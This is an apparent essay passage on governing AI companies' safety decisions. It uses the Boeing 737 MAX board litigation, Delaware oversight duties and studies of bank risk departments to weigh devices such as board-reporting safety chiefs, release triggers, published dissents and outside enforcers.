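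Advisers may also slant what they report. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better by not consulting the loyal one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader stops consulting the informed adviser. Adding a director with the opposite leaning could therefore make an expert colleague less candid.

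Outsiders can learn from a surprising vote only if they hear about it. Boards rarely publish how directors voted, and a founder who overrules a worried ally has good reason to keep that quiet. The ally could resign and explain why, but would lose the founder's trust. That trust may matter more to someone who has invested alongside the founder for twenty years than to a director who joined as a critic.

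## Expertise, legal duty and staff as alternatives to belief

Directors' convictions are hard to verify and can change, so a company may want other ways to make its safety promises believable. It could recruit directors who understand the technology, rely on the law to make them pay attention, or give them staff and rules that work whatever they believe. Aircraft makers and banks have used these methods since before AI companies existed.

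### What Boeing's board did not monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf, arguing that they had failed to oversee safety.

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim to proceed. At that stage Zurn had to assume the allegations were true, and no trial ever tested them. But the shareholders had used their right to inspect company records, so they could point to what was missing from the board's minutes. According to the ruling, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee handled risk but focused on finance. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, no rule required managers to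 report safety problems to the directors, and employees' complaints had no way of reaching them. After the first crash, the board accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

These directors did not know enough and had not arranged to find out. Nearly all of them were outsiders, so a lack of formal independence does not explain the failure. A director frightened of crashes might have demanded safety reports, but a standing agenda item would also have produced them.

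### A duty to find out

The duty that the directors allegedly breached comes from a 1996 Delaware case about the health-care company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, and they must not consciously ignore the system's warnings. Shareholders rarely won such claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Blue Bell's managers had food-safety procedures, but the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, which the court called "mission critical".

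In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place Zurn's decision in a series of rulings that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. Directors fear claims like these more than most because a breach counts as disloyalty, and a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

The Caremark duty would give directors at the laboratory with the dangerous model a good reason to demand the test results, because it makes ignorance riskier for them. But directors who set up a reporting system, read the results and then vote for release have probably done all the duty requires, if the release is legal. The duty therefore does not make a profitable release less attractive to them.

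A statute could change that, because Delaware law does not let directors knowingly break the law for profit, even when the gains exceed the fines. California's SB 53 penalises a company that violates its own published safety framework. Directors who knowingly approved a violation would therefore risk personal liability for a decision that might otherwise be protected as a business judgment. That risk could matter more to them than the maximum fine of $1 million.

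Personal liability is a weaker threat in practice than it sounds. Boeing's directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, but ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement* reports that their insurers paid all of it. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The victims' families had to rely on separate claims against the company.

### Putting safety experts on the board

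The settlement also required Boeing to change its board. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by lawyers for the shareholders, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or overseeing product safety, to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. It also agreed to run a five-year programme in which an ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns. The board had already created its own safety committee in 2019.

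On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair, and that the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. The following month, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

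The accident suggests that expertise on the board cannot make up for poor information from the factory. An engineer on the board can see why missing paperwork about a door plug matters, but only if somebody reports it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*, the ombudsperson reports to a Boeing executive, so an employee's warning would normally pass through management before it reached the board. One accident does not prove that the reforms were useless, since they may have prevented others.

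### Banks with strong risk departments

Banks allow a better test than Boeing because there are many of them and they all went through the same crisis in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk department was, using six facts:

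- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was typically 4.7%. When their index of risk-department strength was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the following year was 5.4% lower in the simplest comparison, which would reduce the typical loss to about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower, which would reduce the loss to about 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk departments before the crisis also had fewer bad loans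 and higher profits during it.

Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out permanent differences in caution between banks as the explanation. But a bank that became more cautious might have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate. The index also combines status, pay, experience and meetings, so it does not show which of these a company should copy.

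Having a chief risk officer was not enough, since every bank in the sample had one by 2008. Over the whole period, however, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. A laboratory that appoints a head of safety but ranks that person well below the head of sales may get little from the appointment.

The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. Ellul and Yerramilli think this is because banks' attitudes to risk are fairly fixed. If AI companies are similar, the ones that most need strong controls will be the least likely to adopt them voluntarily, even after a bad scare.

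### Why experts may favour more risk

After the crisis, many reformers blamed bank directors who did not understand finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested this claim in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, using American commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Their sample had 193 to 322 firms a year from 2003 to 2008. They counted as experts those independent directors who worked at a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally.

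Financial experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the firms had none. Firms with more experts took more risk before the crisis, and large banks with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. Shares in firms with more experts did better in 2006 and worse in the crisis. Once the researchers allowed for property loans, mortgage securities and deposit funding, the link with crisis returns disappeared for the full sample but remained for large banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson's later version (2014), *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, reports a weak link between expertise and good results before the crisis and a strong link with poor results during it.

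The likely reason is that these experts were working for shareholders. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of shareholders' money and gets the rest of its funds from insured deposits. It can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $3 billion and a 10% chance of losing $40 billion. The bet loses $1.3 billion on average, but shareholders gain $2.2 billion on average, because they can lose only their $5 billion and the deposit insurer covers the rest. A director who does not understand the bet may refuse it out of caution, while an expert will see that it is good for shareholders.

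A disaster caused by an AI company can also do most of its harm to outsiders. In the earlier release example, expertise would improve a director's estimate of the risk but not change how much weight the director gave to harm to outsiders. The director who gave it little weight would vote for release even after learning that the risk was 4% rather than 2%.

Minton and colleagues cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that banks inclined to take risks looked for directors who understood them. But Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found similar results in a very different setting. Their paper, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. More financial expertise on the banks' supervisory boards went with more risk and no better performance. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that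 entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

Independence and expertise each seem to be of limited use without the other. In the 2010 study, banks with more independent directors took less risk before the crisis, but independence had no consistent link with returns during it. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that outside directors help least when a company is hard to understand. A safety board therefore needs members who can interpret the test results and have some reason to care about people outside the company. A written mandate or a legal duty could supply that reason if their personal beliefs did not.

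### Keeping a distance from managers

Boards of foundations that own companies have a similar problem, since they must supervise managers without becoming managers themselves. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied foundation-owned companies in Denmark and found that companies performed better where the foundation's board was more distant from the company's managers. Putting different people on the foundation's and the company's boards is one way to create that distance, but OpenAI's two boards share most of their members.

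*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats separation as a way to stop commercial motives from taking over. A finding about business performance isn't enough to support that claim, because a well-supervised company might simply be better at making money. The chapter also cites research suggesting that these companies flourish when foundation directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", but it expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will think this way, given their one-year terms. However, trustees can serve many terms, and Neil "Buddy" Shah has been a trustee since 2023.

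### Devices that do not depend on belief

Directors who are distant from managers find it easier to overrule them but harder to know what they are doing. The following measures address different parts of that problem, and each has a weakness.

| Device | What it mainly improves | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chief reports to the board | Information | Friction with the chief executive | The chief executive still controls the safety chief's pay and career |
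| Staff who work only for the board | Information | Salaries and duplicated work | Managers restrict their access |
| Preset trigger for stopping a release | Willingness | Blocks some safe models | Staff adjust the test, or the board repeals the rule |
| Published votes and dissents | Willingness | Less candid discussion | Directors settle everything before the vote |
| Outside evaluators | Information | Delay and the risk of leaks | The company chooses them and limits what they see |
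| Right to sue for non-shareholders | Willingness, and power to make a decision hold | Weak or hostile lawsuits | Courts act too late or defer to the board |

Some direct evidence on reporting lines comes from Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, which uses detailed data on 85 large American banks. Their shares lost about 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower.

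These differences are very large, but only seven banks had the first arrangement and six had the second, so a few unusual banks could account for them. They also measure outcomes for shareholders, not the public. Still, the direction makes sense, because a risk officer who answers to the chief executive has to report problems to the person most likely to have caused them. At the laboratory, the head of testing could send raw results to the directors and the chief executive at the same time, and only the board could dismiss that person or cut their pay.

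Aebi and colleagues found no benefit from merely having a risk committee. In one of their estimates, having one was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each meeting a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. A committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average was about four. Perhaps some banks created committees for show. Aebi and colleagues also warn that a strong risk officer may hold down profits in good years, when shareholders can see rivals earning more but can't yet see the benefit of caution.

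With its own staff, the board could check what the safety chief sends. Ten engineers at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion that the laboratory's release would earn. OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff, and a cost this low makes that hard to justify on grounds of expense. The engineers would need the right to run their own tests, because otherwise they could only reread management's reports.

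A preset trigger helps with willingness by changing what happens if the directors do nothing. Without one, somebody has to propose stopping a release and win a majority. The company could instead require four of its five directors to vote for releasing any model above the danger threshold. In the earlier example, two worried directors lost to three who cared mainly about revenue. Under this rule, those two could block the release. The company would still need some people with unusual convictions, but fewer of them.

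Banks use something similar when their boards set a "risk appetite", a statement of how much risk the bank may take. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank groups, finds that those adopting such practices performed significantly better. But a bank can measure many of its risks daily, while an AI company may have only a few disputed tests. A board majority could also repeal the rule once it became inconvenient. Putting the rule in the charter would prevent directors from repealing it alone, but a controlling founder could still supply the shareholder votes needed to amend the charter.

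Publishing votes would make it more embarrassing for a director to abandon a known position. The US Federal Reserve already names the officials who vote against its interest-rate decisions. Listed companies, including AI companies, have a much narrower duty. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, and an executive knows about the disagreement, the company must disclose it and file any letter the director wrote about it. A company could also promise to publish any dissent from a decision to release a model above its threshold, leaving out details that would help attackers, so that directors could dissent publicly without giving up their seats.

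Outside evaluators are most useful when their information does not come from managers. If managers report 60% of dangerous results to the board, and an evaluator with separate access catches half of the rest, the board learns of 80%. If the evaluator sees only what managers choose to share, the board still learns of only 60% and may feel safer than it should. The FAA was a powerful outside evaluator of Boeing, but it delegated part of its certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

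A right to sue would change the present law most, because the people a safety promise protects usually cannot enforce it now. Extending that right to everyone would be a mistake, because rivals would use it. Musk was running a competing AI company when he sued OpenAI over its mission. A better choice would be one named enforcer with no stake in the industry. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on its behalf, so its creator must appoint an enforcer. Anthropic's trust could have had an independent one from the start, instead of relying on the company and its long-term stockholders.

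An enforcer would need money for lawyers and the right to see test results before a release. The Boeing shareholders got their documents only after 346 people had died, and a court can do little after an irreversible accident except award damages.
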